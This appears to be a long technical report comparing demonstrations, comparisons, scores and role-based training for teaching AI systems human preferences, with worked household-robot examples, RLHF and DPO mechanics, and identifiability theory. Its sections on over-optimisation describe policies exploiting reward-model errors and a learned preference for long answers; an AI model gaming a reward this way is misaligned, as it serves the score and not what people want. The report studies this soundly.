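# Teaching AI systems what people want: demonstrations and role-based training compared with reward signals

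## The ways a person can tell a learning system what they want

In learning from human feedback, a machine learning system gets its goal from people, usually because nobody can write that goal down as a formula. There is a formula for winning at chess, but not for a good summary or a kitchen that looks the way its owner likes it. The feedback can come through several channels. People can score what the system does, choose between two of its attempts, show it what they want, correct it, comment in writing, or work beside it while it infers what they want. A score or a choice contains very little data, so it seems natural that a richer channel should teach a person's preferences better. That is an empirical question, and it is hard to settle because many methods that collect rich feedback reduce it to a single number along the way.

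### One chore, six channels

The owner of a robot that empties the dishwasher might want the mugs beside the kettle, the glasses upside down and nothing on top of an old blue bowl. The robot cannot learn these preferences just by looking at the kitchen. This is normal in household robotics. *Pack It My Way* (2026) notes that people have to supply aims that the physical scene alone does not reveal. The bowl is also a typical case, since *EgoAsk* (2026) includes ownership, emotional value and daily routine among the things a household robot needs to know about objects.

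The owner could wait until the robot has put the last plate away and give the job six out of ten. Or she could watch two complete attempts and say that she prefers the second. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) defines such a comparison as feedback in which the person only watches, and explicitly judges several pieces of behaviour relative to one another in order to evaluate them.

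She could also demonstrate the task by putting the dishes away herself in view of the robot's camera or by guiding its arm with her hands. People get better at guiding the arm over several sessions, which is why *Longitudinal Robot Learning from Demonstration with Care Providers in a Home Environment* (2026) proposes an evaluation over repeated visits.

A person can also give a smaller piece of feedback by correcting the system. For example, after a robot puts a mug on the top shelf, the person might move it next to the kettle. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a correction always refers to something the system has just done. Designers generally combine corrections with other kinds of feedback.

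Written feedback would be a typed line such as "glasses upside down, please, and keep the blue bowl on top". In a user study for *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), participants typed corrections like this to change how a robot behaved. The researchers then combined those corrections with expert demonstrations, and a physical robot arm had learned the intended preference by the end. The researchers had chosen the preferences beforehand, such as avoiding electronics while carrying coffee. The study therefore shows that people can put a preference they are given into usable words, but it does not test how well they express their own.

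Finally, she could say nothing and empty the top rack while the robot empties the bottom one. *PARAssist* (2026) describes an earlier robot that watched a person do their share of a joint task, such as making pizza, and estimated the order in which they liked to work. That robot also took yes-or-no feedback from buttons on the table.

Lists of channels vary. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) also has six, but it leaves out working side by side and includes descriptions, in which a person attaches a value to a feature of the situation, such as rating an upright glass as bad.

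### From choices to a number

A policy is the rule a system uses to choose its next action from what it observes. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives the simple example of a thermostat, which turns the heater on below 70°F and off otherwise. In modern systems the rule is a neural network. A trajectory is one complete run of behaviour, such as everything the robot does from the first plate to the last, or a chatbot's whole answer. A scalar reward is a single number measuring how good a piece of behaviour was. Reinforcement learning changes the policy by trial and error to increase the average reward it collects.

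Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known way to turn human judgements into a numerical reward. Lambert describes three steps in the classic version, which OpenAI used for its InstructGPT model in 2022. OpenAI first trained a language model to reproduce roughly 10,000 mostly human-written answers. It then collected human judgements on pairs of answers to about 33,000 prompts and used them to train a reward model, a second network that reads a prompt and an answer and outputs a scalar reward. Finally, the language model wrote answers to about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored them, and reinforcement learning adjusted the language model to earn higher scores. Recipes in 2026 have many more rounds and often add rewards from automatic checks, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct.

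The second step needs a bridge from choices to numbers. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two trajectories, the probability that a person prefers A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A))).

Suppose the reward model gives one dishwasher run a reward of 2 and another 0.5. The formula then predicts that the owner will pick the first run with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−1.5)), or about 82%. Rewards of 102 and 100.5 would give the same probability, because only the difference matters. Training adjusts the reward model to make people's actual choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each choice is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave it, which here is about 0.2 if the owner picks the first run and 1.7 if she picks the second. Some versions divide the difference by a noise term. A noise term of 3 would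 lower the probability of picking the first run to about 62%.

A reward model has to compress many things into one number. In *Lecture 8* of a course on the subject, Lambert lists honesty, tone, format and length among them, along with the annotator's culture and how the labelling screen influenced their choices.

Some methods skip the separate reward model. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) derives the most popular of these, direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO uses the same comparisons and formula, but replaces r with a reward implicit in the policy, which measures how much more probable the policy makes an answer than the original model did. Training then directly raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one.

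### When the number stops being a good guide

A reward model is an estimate, and a policy optimised hard enough against it exploits its errors. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They needed a measure of "true" quality that they could check many thousands of times. Collecting that many judgements from people would have been too expensive, so they used a large reward model, with 6 billion parameters, in place of human judges. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained smaller reward models on those labels, then optimised answers against the smaller models alone.

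The score from the small model kept rising, while the gold score rose at first, peaked, and then fell. Over-optimisation begins at that peak, after which the policy's score on the learned reward still rises but its true quality drops. In best-of-n sampling, the system writes n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. For this method, the gold score followed the curve d(α − βd), where d measures how far the answers have moved from those of the original model, and α and β are constants that depend on the reward model. The gain is greatest at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at twice that distance. This is why the last step of RLHF normally includes a penalty for drifting away from the original model.

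Over-optimisation differs from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on new ones. An over-optimised policy scores better on new cases too, as Lambert stresses in *Lecture 9*, but the score measures the wrong thing.

More comparisons help, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the true gain grows roughly as the square root of either the logarithm of the number of comparisons or the distance the policy may move from its starting point, whichever is smaller. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles the logarithm, so it raises the ceiling on the gain by only about 40%. They tested the law with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, and it explained at least 97% of the variation. Both this experiment and the earlier one used a network in place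 of a human, and real people are less consistent.

### Learning from demonstrations

The simplest way to use a demonstration is to copy it. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers train a language model to give high probability to the answers in a set of demonstrations. Roboticists call the same method behavioural cloning, and it uses no reward. Its weakness is that a small mistake can put the system in a situation the expert never faced, where it has nothing to copy. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, give the standard result that in the worst case the number of mistakes grows with the square of the task's length, so doubling the length can quadruple the mistakes.

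Inverse reinforcement learning uses the same demonstrations to infer a reward that would explain them. Usually, more than one reward fits. If an owner always puts mugs beside the kettle, the system might infer a reward for short walks when making tea, and a robot with that reward would put a new teapot near the kettle too. The system might equally infer a reward for keeping mugs out of a toddler's reach.

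Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, introduced a more direct method that trains two networks against each other. One is a classifier that learns to distinguish the expert's behaviour from the learner's. The other is the learner's policy, which gets a higher reward the more its behaviour looks like the expert's to the classifier. The policy therefore learns from a numerical reward, even though the person supplies only demonstrations. Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, illustrates one round with made-up scores. The classifier gives the expert's run 0.9 and the learner's 0.3. The learner practises until it gets 0.7, which raises its reward, −ln(1 − score), from about 0.36 to 1.2. The classifier then trains on the new behaviour, gets better at detecting it and lowers the learner's score to 0.5, and the next round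 begins.

### Training with roles

This report uses "role-based training", which is not a settled technical term, to mean training in which one party, the principal, knows the goal, and another, the assistant, has to work it out by interacting with the principal. The principal can be a person or a program that plays one. In the household experiments of *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2025), for example, a robot has to find out through conversation what the person described in each of ten profiles wants. One of these people is about to go on vacation and would like all valuables in a safe. Theorists model such situations formally as assistance games, in which both parties share one reward that only the principal knows.

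The term "role-based training" describes who knows what during training, but it doesn't specify how the assistant learns. In many setups, the assistant learns from a scalar reward at the end of each round.

### What people supply, what training optimises, what the system sees

The cases so far differ in what the person supplies, what the training algorithm optimises, and what the finished system observes when in use.

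| Method | The person supplies | The algorithm optimises | The finished system observes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning, behavioural cloning | Demonstrations | Probability of the demonstrated actions | The prompt or the scene |
| RLHF | Comparisons, after a first round of demonstrations | Scalar reward from a reward model, minus a penalty for drift | The prompt |
| DPO | Comparisons | Probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones | The prompt |
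| Adversarial imitation | Demonstrations | Scalar reward from a classifier | The scene |
| Language model that reads an owner's tidying examples | A few examples | Nothing further | The scene and the examples |

The same kind of feedback can appear in more than one row. *RLHF-Blender* (2023) observes that a demonstration can train the policy directly, or can go to a reward model as an example of behaviour that deserves the highest possible reward. The last column, which is easy to overlook, covers what the system has available when it is in use. A chatbot trained with RLHF receives the user's message but no reward, because the reward existed only in training. The tidying robot in the bottom row still has its owner's examples available while it works.

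So "demonstrations against rewards" can refer to three different experiments. In the first, half the annotators write answers and the other half choose between answers, which tests what people should supply. In the second, two algorithms learn from identical demonstrations. Ho and Ermon did this with a simulated humanoid that had to run without falling over, and according to Santana, adversarial imitation beat behavioural cloning, by the widest margin when demonstrations were scarce. The better method used a reward, but no person had scored anything, so the result doesn't help an owner choose between giving demonstrations and giving scores. In the third, training stays the same and researchers vary what the finished system sees, giving it three of the owner's examples in one condition and her average rating in the other.

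### What a fair comparison holds equal

Ways of telling a learning system what you want differ greatly in how much human time they take. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) cites a finding that labellers take about three times as long to give written feedback as to state a preference. Demonstrations also typically cost more to collect than preferences, according to Zeng and colleagues, because most people find it much easier to tell which of two answers is better than to write the better one.

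An experiment therefore cannot equalise both time and the number of examples, and it ought to report both. Counting examples also takes care, because someone who ranks four answers produces six pairs in one sitting. If the law that Aouad and colleagues found holds, going from 100,000 comparisons to 200,000 raises the attainable gain by about 3%, so a large mismatch in numbers may matter little at that scale. It may matter a great deal when there are few comparisons, since Gao and colleagues saw almost no learning from fewer than about 2,000.

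Computing power is harder to match. Behavioural cloning trains on a fixed set of examples, while adversarial imitation and RLHF have to run the policy repeatedly to observe its behaviour. A reward-based method may therefore do better because its policy was run more during training. Matching how far each policy drifts from its starting point can't replace matching computing power, since Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning drifts much further than best-of-n sampling for a similar gain.

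The starting model matters because a strong one has less left to learn. In the same experiments, a 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from a reward model than a 1.2-billion-parameter policy did. A more common mistake in comparing two methods is to start one from a model already trained with the other. Zeng and colleagues report that models trained with SFT alone are widely observed to do worse than models trained with SFT and then RLHF. That is a good reason to use both, but the second group learned from both demonstrations and comparisons, so the result doesn't show which works better.

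The choice of judge can also affect the comparison. Lambert reports that preference training reliably raises scores from language-model judges, but that the gains do not carry over proportionally to real use. Average users also prefer longer answers, and reward models learn this preference, which policies then exploit. A judge with the same preference will favour the reward-trained system regardless of its other merits. Anthropic's researchers partly addressed this by splitting their preference data in half, training against a reward model built from one half and scoring with a reward model built from the other. However, both halves came from the same pool of judgements, so any preference for length in it would appear in both models.

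## Theory: what demonstrations, comparisons and scores can reveal

A person who picks the better of two attempts at unloading a dishwasher is choosing between two options, while one who unloads it herself is choosing from all the ways she could have done it. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treated both as choices in a general model of feedback, which can be used to calculate how much a system can learn from each type of feedback. One demonstration tends to reveal more than one comparison, but a very long series of comparisons can settle questions that no number of demonstrations can. Both results depend on assumptions about how people choose, which behaviour alone cannot confirm.

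### Feedback as a choice

In reward-rational choice, every piece of feedback is a choice from a set of options. The probability that the person picks option c is

P(c) = exp(β × r(c)) / (the sum of exp(β × r) over all the options),

where r(c) is the reward of the behaviour that c stands for. The number β (beta) measures how reliably the person picks the best option. At zero she picks at random, and at very high values she almost always gets it right. With two options and β = 1, this is the Bradley-Terry model.

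The formula is a human model, an account of how people act that a learning system uses to interpret what they do. To apply the formula to a new kind of feedback, a designer has to specify which options the person had and which behaviour each one stands for.

| Feedback | The person chooses from | The choice stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two runs on offer | The run she picks |
| Demonstration | Every run she could have performed | The run she performs |
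| Correction | Every push she could have given the robot's arm | The robot's planned run, bent to fit the push |
| Written instruction | Every instruction she could have given | All the runs that obey the instruction |
| Approval or disapproval | A plus or a minus | The robot's run for a plus, the run she expected for a minus |
| Switching the robot off | Off, or doing nothing | Stopping there, or letting the robot finish |

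The options that a person passes over matter too. Jeon and colleagues give the example of the instruction "Do not go into the water". A robot that stands still obeys it, but someone who wanted the robot to stand still would have said so. Likewise, someone who hits the off switch has decided that a gentler correction wouldn't be enough. Experiments show that people reward and punish a robot according to how well it did relative to their expectations, so a thumbs-up is also a comparison, with a run that the person may only have imagined.

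### A worked example with mugs

Suppose a robot is learning which of four shelves the mugs go on. It has three equally likely hypotheses about what its owner wants, and each assigns different rewards to the shelves.

| What the owner may want | Top shelf | Second shelf | Third shelf | Bottom shelf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mugs out of a toddler's reach | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Mugs handy for adults | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
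| Mugs handy for older children | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 |

The owner demonstrates by putting a mug on the top shelf. With β = 1, someone who wants mugs out of a toddler's reach would do this with probability e³ / (e³ + e¹ + e⁰ + e⁰), or about 81%. Someone with either of the other wants would do it about 4% of the time. Since the three wants were equally likely at first, the robot divides 81 by the sum of 81, 4 and 4, which raises its probability for the toddler explanation from 33% to about 91%.

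Suppose the robot instead asks her to choose between the top shelf and the second shelf, and she picks the top one. The probability of the toddler explanation rises only to about 62%. Someone with that goal would give this answer 88% of the time, and someone who wants mugs handy for adults would give it only 5% of the time. But neither shelf suits someone who wants mugs handy for older children, so that person would pick the top shelf half the time, and the robot still assigns that explanation a probability of 35%.

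A better question would have been whether she prefers the top shelf to the third. If she does, the probability of the toddler explanation rises to 75%, and both answers together raise it to 96%, more than the demonstration did. Comparisons usually take less effort than demonstrations, so they can teach more per minute even when a demonstration teaches more per example.

An exact score could reveal more than either a demonstration or a comparison. If the owner could report that the top shelf was worth 3 on the robot's scale, only the toddler explanation would fit. But owners don't know the robot's scale, and a person's six out of ten may mean something different next week. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, note that people often find it far easier to express preferences than to give calibrated scores.

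Jeon and colleagues tested demonstrations against comparisons in a simulation where a program learned what a simulated person valued in routes through small grid worlds. The program picked the most informative question at each of ten steps. It learned most from demonstrations at the start, but comparisons were more useful later, when it was refining a good estimate. Using both led to smaller errors than demonstrations alone and took fewer questions than comparisons alone. However, the simulated person never made a mistake, and a demonstration counted as one question, as did a comparison.

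### When the robot is wrong about the options

Suppose the owner wants the mugs out of a toddler's reach but can't reach the top shelf, so she puts the mug on the second shelf. A robot that assumes she could have used any shelf assigns a probability of about 84% to the wrong goal, keeping mugs handy for adults, and only 11% to the right one. A robot that took her height into account would assign them 58% and 39%. It would still favour the wrong goal, but it would be uncertain enough to have a good reason to ask her.

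Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, studied this kind of error. In their example, a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts because she never noticed the cheaper one, and a robot infers that she likes flashy packaging. They also simulated such errors in grid worlds with patches of lava. The typical error did no harm, because the robot ended up with an equally good route. The average loss of reward was 0.23 when, as with the peanuts, the robot assumed the person had all her real options plus a better one that she lacked. It was 2.06 when the person also had options that the robot had overlooked, and the worst case was 24.7. In the worst cases, a person with only bad routes available showed the least bad one, which was the worst of all the routes the robot considered. The robot then learned the opposite of what she wanted and favoured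 long routes through lava.

Demonstrations are more prone to this problem than comparisons, because the options in a comparison are visible. Freedman and colleagues suggest that robots should err on the side of assuming people had many options.

People also choose badly among the options they do have. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) offers some reassurance by showing that, under certain conditions, small errors in the human model lead only to small errors in the inferred reward, and a better human model always gives a better reward. A known bias can even make preferences easier to infer. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person keeps away from a hole whichever of two prizes she prefers, so her route doesn't reveal her preference. An overly optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the prize she prefers, so her route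 does reveal it.

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) tested whether people's biases can be learned from data instead of assumed, with mixed results. A learned model of how people plan could be more accurate than a wrong assumption, but the approximations needed to learn it reduced accuracy by far more than the learned model improved it.

### What endless data would leave open

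Even with unlimited data and a correct model of human behavior, several reward functions may fit equally well, a problem called partial identifiability. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) shows which reward functions various kinds of feedback cannot rule out.

Some of the ambiguity is harmless. Suppose a robot gets an extra point whenever it picks up a mug and loses the point when it puts the mug down. If later rewards count as much as earlier ones, the gains and losses cancel out by the end of the job and don't change the best way to do it. This is a simple case of potential shaping, which adds the term γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each step. Here s and s′ are the situations before and after the step, Φ assigns a value to every situation, and γ is the number that a reward is multiplied by for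 each step of delay.

Other kinds of ambiguity can be harmful. Suppose that anyone who carries a whole stack of plates drops it one time in ten. One possible reward is zero whether or not the plates are dropped. Another is 1 for a safe trip and −9 for a drop. Both average zero per trip, so nobody could tell them apart by watching an expert work in this kitchen.

| Unlimited feedback of this kind | What it leaves open |
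|---|---|
| Demonstrations by a perfect expert | Any change that keeps the same actions best |
| Demonstrations by an expert who errs in line with the formula | Potential shaping, and any change that keeps each action's average reward the same |
| Exact total scores for complete runs | Potential shaping that adds nothing to any total, and the reward for steps that no run can reach |
| Comparisons of complete runs, with errors in line with the formula | Potential shaping that adds the same amount to every total, and the reward for steps that no run can reach |
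| Comparisons of parts of runs, with errors in line with the formula | Only the reward for steps that cannot happen |
| Comparisons of parts of runs, without errors | The scale of the reward, in some environments everything but the order and the zero point, and the reward for steps that cannot happen |

How often the person errs shows how much better one run is than another, because someone who follows the formula mixes up two runs more often when they are close in value. Someone who never errs reveals only the order of the runs, which isn't enough when outcomes are uncertain. For example, a robot may learn that its owner prefers a tidy kitchen to a half-tidy one, and a half-tidy one to a mess, without learning whether she would risk a mess for a chance of a tidy kitchen.

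Unlimited comparisons can therefore reveal more than unlimited demonstrations, although in the mug example a single demonstration revealed more than a single comparison. In the plates example, this is because the owner can compare a safe trip with one that ended in a drop, whereas an expert can demonstrate only the decision to carry the stack. This advantage may be small in practice. Skalse and colleagues stress that their results on comparisons depend heavily on the exact pattern of errors and on unlimited data, neither of which real feedback provides.

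For a robot that stays in one kitchen, most of this ambiguity is harmless, because all the rewards that fit the data lead to the same behaviour. Comparisons without errors are the main exception. The ambiguity matters more when the robot moves to a new kitchen. If wet plates slip half the time there, a reward that ignores drops still gives the trip a value of zero, while a reward of 1 for safety and −9 for a drop gives it a value of −4. Skalse and colleagues prove a much stronger result. If the reward depends on how an action turns out, and the data reveal only its average over outcomes, the learned reward can take any value for actions whose outcomes have different probabilities in the new environment.

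This theorem applies even to unlimited demonstrations from one kitchen. Adding a second kind of feedback helps only if it can determine something the first cannot, and within one environment most kinds leave similar things undetermined. Demonstrations from several kitchens may therefore be more useful than several kinds of feedback from one kitchen.

These theorems establish only whether the feedback is good enough. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, instead measure how much reward the ambiguity could lose, and choose the action with the smallest worst-case loss. Suppose that carrying wet plates one at a time has a reward of −1. If drops don't matter, this loses 1 point compared with carrying the stack. If they do matter, carrying the stack loses 3 points compared with carrying single plates. A robot that has to pick one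 method should therefore carry single plates, and its worst-case loss of 1 measures how far the feedback falls short of what the job requires.

### Telling wants from mistakes

All these results assume a model of the human. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved that a system cannot work out from behaviour alone both what a person wants and how well she pursues it.

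We can describe a person as a reward plus a planner, which turns the reward into behaviour, biases included. With a strange enough planner, any reward fits any behaviour. Someone who puts her mugs on the top shelf may want them there. She may instead want them anywhere else but reliably do the opposite of what she wants. Or she may have no preference and put them there out of habit. All three explanations predict the same behaviour in every situation, so watching her for longer can't show which is right.

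The mug calculation avoided this problem by assuming that β was positive. With β = −1, which describes someone who tends to choose badly, the same demonstration would have lowered the probability of the toddler explanation to about 2%.

The competing explanations can all be plausible. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, a poker player, Alice, has a very strong hand and calls a bet from Bob, who has been playing with great confidence. She may want his money and trust the odds, which favour her. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and take his confidence as a sign that his hand is even stronger.

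A learner that prefers the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour may well choose an absurd one. Armstrong and Mindermann define simplicity as the length of the shortest computer program that produces the reward and the planner. A program that treats a person as wanting nothing only has to describe her behaviour. A sensible explanation must also specify which parts of her behaviour are mistakes, and how big they are. For example, it would have to account for how irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for goods, an effect that seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Simplicity also does little to separate a person's values from their exact opposite, because a program can reverse both the reward and the planner with a few extra symbols.

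Armstrong and Mindermann show that the absurd explanations are close to the simplest, but they only conjecture that the sensible one is more complex. People's behaviour does come from wants and limited abilities, so the shortest program that reproduces it might contain both. Even a difference of a few symbols could be enough to reject the absurd explanations, just as scientists readily reject theories that contain a pointless double negative. But a physicist loses little by choosing wrongly between two theories that make identical predictions, whereas a robot that reverses its owner's values will work against her. Penalising slow programs doesn't solve the problem either, since the explanation that the owner wants nothing runs as fast as any.

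A more practical reply is that people infer each other's wants all the time. Armstrong and Mindermann agree, and conclude that people must share assumptions about which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Designers can build such assumptions into a robot. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (2022) assumes that a system with full knowledge of someone's behaviour and irrationality could deduce her preferences.

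Richer feedback still requires assumptions. A typed comment is behaviour too, and it reveals a preference only if people mostly mean what they write. That assumption is weaker than assuming that they unload dishwashers in the best possible way.

### How copied mistakes add up

Behavioural cloning copies what a person does without having to work out what she wants, but its mistakes compound. A robot that gets only 1% of steps wrong in familiar situations could, in the worst case, get every step wrong after its first mistake.

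Such a robot makes about 0.5 mistakes on average in a task of 10 steps, 2 in a task of 20 steps and 37 in a task of 100 steps. A robot that always recovered at once would make 0.1, 0.2 and 1. A longer task gives the robot more chances to go wrong and leaves more steps for it to get wrong afterwards. While the number of mistakes is small, it is close to εT²/2, where ε is the error rate and T the number of steps. In many real tasks mistakes do less damage, since a mug that is slightly off-centre doesn't ruin the rest of the job.

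Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed a classic remedy in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2011). The learner acts, and the expert then shows what she would have done in the situations the learner reached. The training data therefore cover the learner's own mistakes, so it can benefit from practice even though the method uses demonstrations and no reward.

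The case for this kind of practice is weaker for language models. A language model normally adds text piece by piece and can't delete what it has written. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues point out in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025) that this makes it unclear whether practice helps by teaching the model to recover from mistakes.

### Why judging may be easier to learn than producing

Swamy and colleagues try to explain why online methods such as RLHF often work better than offline methods such as ordinary DPO. In DPO, the policy learns only from a fixed set of human comparisons, whereas in RLHF it also writes new answers, which a reward model scores. The advantage is puzzling because no person judges the new answers, so the only human judgements available are those in the original comparisons. The data processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory, guarantees that no calculation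 on a set of data can add information about its source. Passing the comparisons through a reward model therefore cannot add information about what people prefer, and may lose some.

Swamy and colleagues proved that the two routes should lead to the same policy if optimisation is perfect and the reward model and policy can express the same set of rewards. They then tested this on a summarisation task. Both versions started from the same model, were trained on the same human comparisons and used the same algorithm, DPO. In the online version, the policy generated 25 summaries for each prompt, the reward model ranked them, and the best and worst became a new training pair. With OpenAI's language model GPT-4o as the judge, the online version's win rate was about 10 to 12 percentage points higher, and this gap stayed roughly constant with smaller fractions of the data.

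The proposed explanation is that judging is easier to learn than producing. In a maze, for example, a system can learn to judge routes from comparisons in which those that reach the exit without crossing a wall beat all the others. To walk through the maze, it has to learn the right direction at every point. If summarising works the same way, a limited set of comparisons can be enough to train a good judge of summaries but not a good writer of them. Practising against the judge then limits the search to policies that are best by some fairly simple standard, while offline training searches through all policies.

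Several rival explanations fitted the evidence less well. Nearly tripling the practice data barely improved the results, which counts against the idea that extra practice makes the optimisation easier. Online training also kept its advantage when all the comparisons involved summaries from a single model, so reward models' better use of varied data seems unlikely to explain it. Reward models much smaller than the policy picked out good summaries about as well as larger ones, which makes sense if judging summaries is relatively simple.

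The explanation also predicts that online training should lose its advantage when judging is as hard as producing. Swamy and colleagues tested this in two ways. They asked for two-word summaries, which are about as easy to write as to judge, and online training gained about one percentage point at most. They also scored summaries by their overlap with a human-written reference summary. A judge needs to know the reference to score this way, and a system that knows the reference can copy it. Online training gained nothing in this second test.

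This is good evidence for summarisation, but the experiments covered only that task and the Pythia family of models. Two-word summaries may also leave little room for any method to improve. If the explanation is right, the advantage should disappear with unlimited comparisons, because the data would then show what to write in every situation.

Since both versions learned from the same human comparisons, the experiment doesn't show whether developers should collect comparisons or demonstrations. But the argument also applies to demonstrations, and it is the classic case for inverse reinforcement learning, since the reward behind an expert's behaviour may be much simpler than the behaviour itself. Practice is useful only if it brings in such a reward. Swamy and colleagues prove that in one simple method, which trains a model to prefer demonstrations to its own attempts, the average update is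 the same as in SFT.

### One number as a measure of value

A scalar reward can be a channel for telling a robot what its owner wants, as when she gives it six out of ten, or a representation, a number inside the robot that stands for how good a piece of behaviour is. A robot that learns from demonstrations may store what it has learned as a scalar reward. So even if people convey little by giving scores, a single number might still be able to represent what they want.

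The best-known dispute over scalar reward is about what it can represent. Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton argue in *Reward Is Enough* (2021) that maximising a single reward in a rich environment could be enough to produce all the abilities people associate with intelligence. To keep a kitchen as clean as possible, for example, a robot would need to recognise dirt, handle utensils and understand what people say about their plans. In their account, the reward can combine several objectives, and people can supply it through clicks, surveys or sentences.

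Another, older argument for a single number comes from von Neumann and Morgenstern. In the 1940s, they proved that anyone whose choices between gambles meet a few consistency conditions acts as if she were maximising the average of one number. But someone who would accept no extra risk to a child, however small, for any amount of tidiness breaks one of those conditions.

Vamplew, Smith and colleagues replied to Silver and colleagues in *Scalar Reward Is Not Enough* (2022). They argue for a separate reward for each objective, partly because a system can then adjust to new priorities without learning everything again. They also point out that a weighted sum of objectives can rule out reasonable compromises. Suppose a robot can unload quickly, scoring 10 for speed and 0 for care, carefully, scoring 0 for speed and 10 for care, or at a moderate pace, scoring 4 for each. The moderate pace has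 a weighted average of 4 whatever the weights, and one of the extremes always has at least 5, so the moderate pace never has the highest average. An owner who wants some of both would still choose it.

A single number can represent her choice if it equals the lower of the two totals, so the example counts against weighted sums, not scalars in general. But reinforcement learning normally maximises a sum of rewards for individual steps, and the lower of two totals is not such a sum.

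In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), Abel, Dabney and colleagues studied which tasks rewards for individual steps can express. A Markov reward depends only on the current step, not on earlier ones. They considered three ways of specifying a task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of trajectories. For each, they proved that there are tasks that no Markov reward can express. They also provided efficient algorithms that find a suitable reward or determine that none exists.

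Suppose an owner wants mugs and glasses in the same cupboard and doesn't mind which one. The robot puts away the mugs and then the glasses, but its description of the situation doesn't include where the mugs went. The reward for the glasses should be higher in whichever cupboard holds the mugs, but a Markov reward can't depend on this because it uses only the current description and the robot's action. The designer can solve this by adding the mugs' location to the description or by rewarding the complete run. This limit matters less for language models because their usual reward models already score complete answers.

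Scores for complete runs have a different limit. Pukdee and colleagues work out when a Bradley-Terry model can reproduce people's choices exactly, and their condition implies that the odds must multiply. If people prefer A to B by two to one, and B to C by two to one, they must prefer A to C by four to one. Groups can easily break this rule. Suppose three housemates rank three kitchen layouts as A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two out of three prefer A to B, and two out of three prefer B to C, but two out of three also prefer C to A.

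No set of scores can express this cycle, although scores could represent any one housemate's ranking. If each pair came up equally often, a Bradley-Terry model would give all three layouts the same score. Swamy and colleagues suggest research on models that take two options together as input and predict which one people will choose. Such a model could represent the cycle, but it couldn't identify the best layout, because the housemates don't agree on one.

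## Theory: learning a goal by working with the person who has it

Assistance games, the formal model of role-based training, allow for a person to teach a robot by acting differently when she knows it is watching. For example, an owner unloading the dishwasher alone would use the nearest cupboard, but if she knows her robot is watching, she might open the far one too, to show it where the spare mugs go.

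### The rules of the game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, defined the standard version. It has these parts:

- a set of states s, such as all the places where the dishes could be
- a set of actions for the principal and another for the assistant
- a rule that gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and both actions
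- a reward R(s, a_H, a_A; θ) that both players share, where a_H and a_A are the principal's and the assistant's actions and θ (theta) is a hidden parameter standing for what the principal wants
- a probability distribution over starting states and values of θ, which both players know
- a discount factor γ for delayed rewards.

The game starts with a state and a value of θ drawn at random, and only the principal sees θ. At every step both players see the state, act, and see what the other did. The assistant's policy can depend only on the history of states and actions, while the principal's can also depend on θ. The reward is a scalar, but it gives the assistant no feedback because the assistant's policy doesn't use it. The principal's actions are the assistant's only evidence about θ.

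The game does not reward teaching or learning directly, but both can increase the pair's reward by giving the assistant more information about θ. The game also avoids a mistake in the simplest use of inverse reinforcement learning, where a robot adopts the reward it has inferred as its own. Such a robot might watch its owner drink coffee in the morning and then try to get coffee for itself.

### Paperclips and staples

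In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a person makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each by hand. The robot watches and then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, and the robot initially treats every value of θ from 0 to 1 as equally likely.

Suppose θ is 0.49. Two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each item is worth 1.00, so a person acting alone would make two staples. A robot that expects this kind of expert behaviour learns only that θ is below 0.5. It does best by acting on the average of the values still possible, 0.25, so it makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each instead, the robot infers that she values the two about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. She loses 0.02 on the items she makes herself but gains 4.1 on the robot's.

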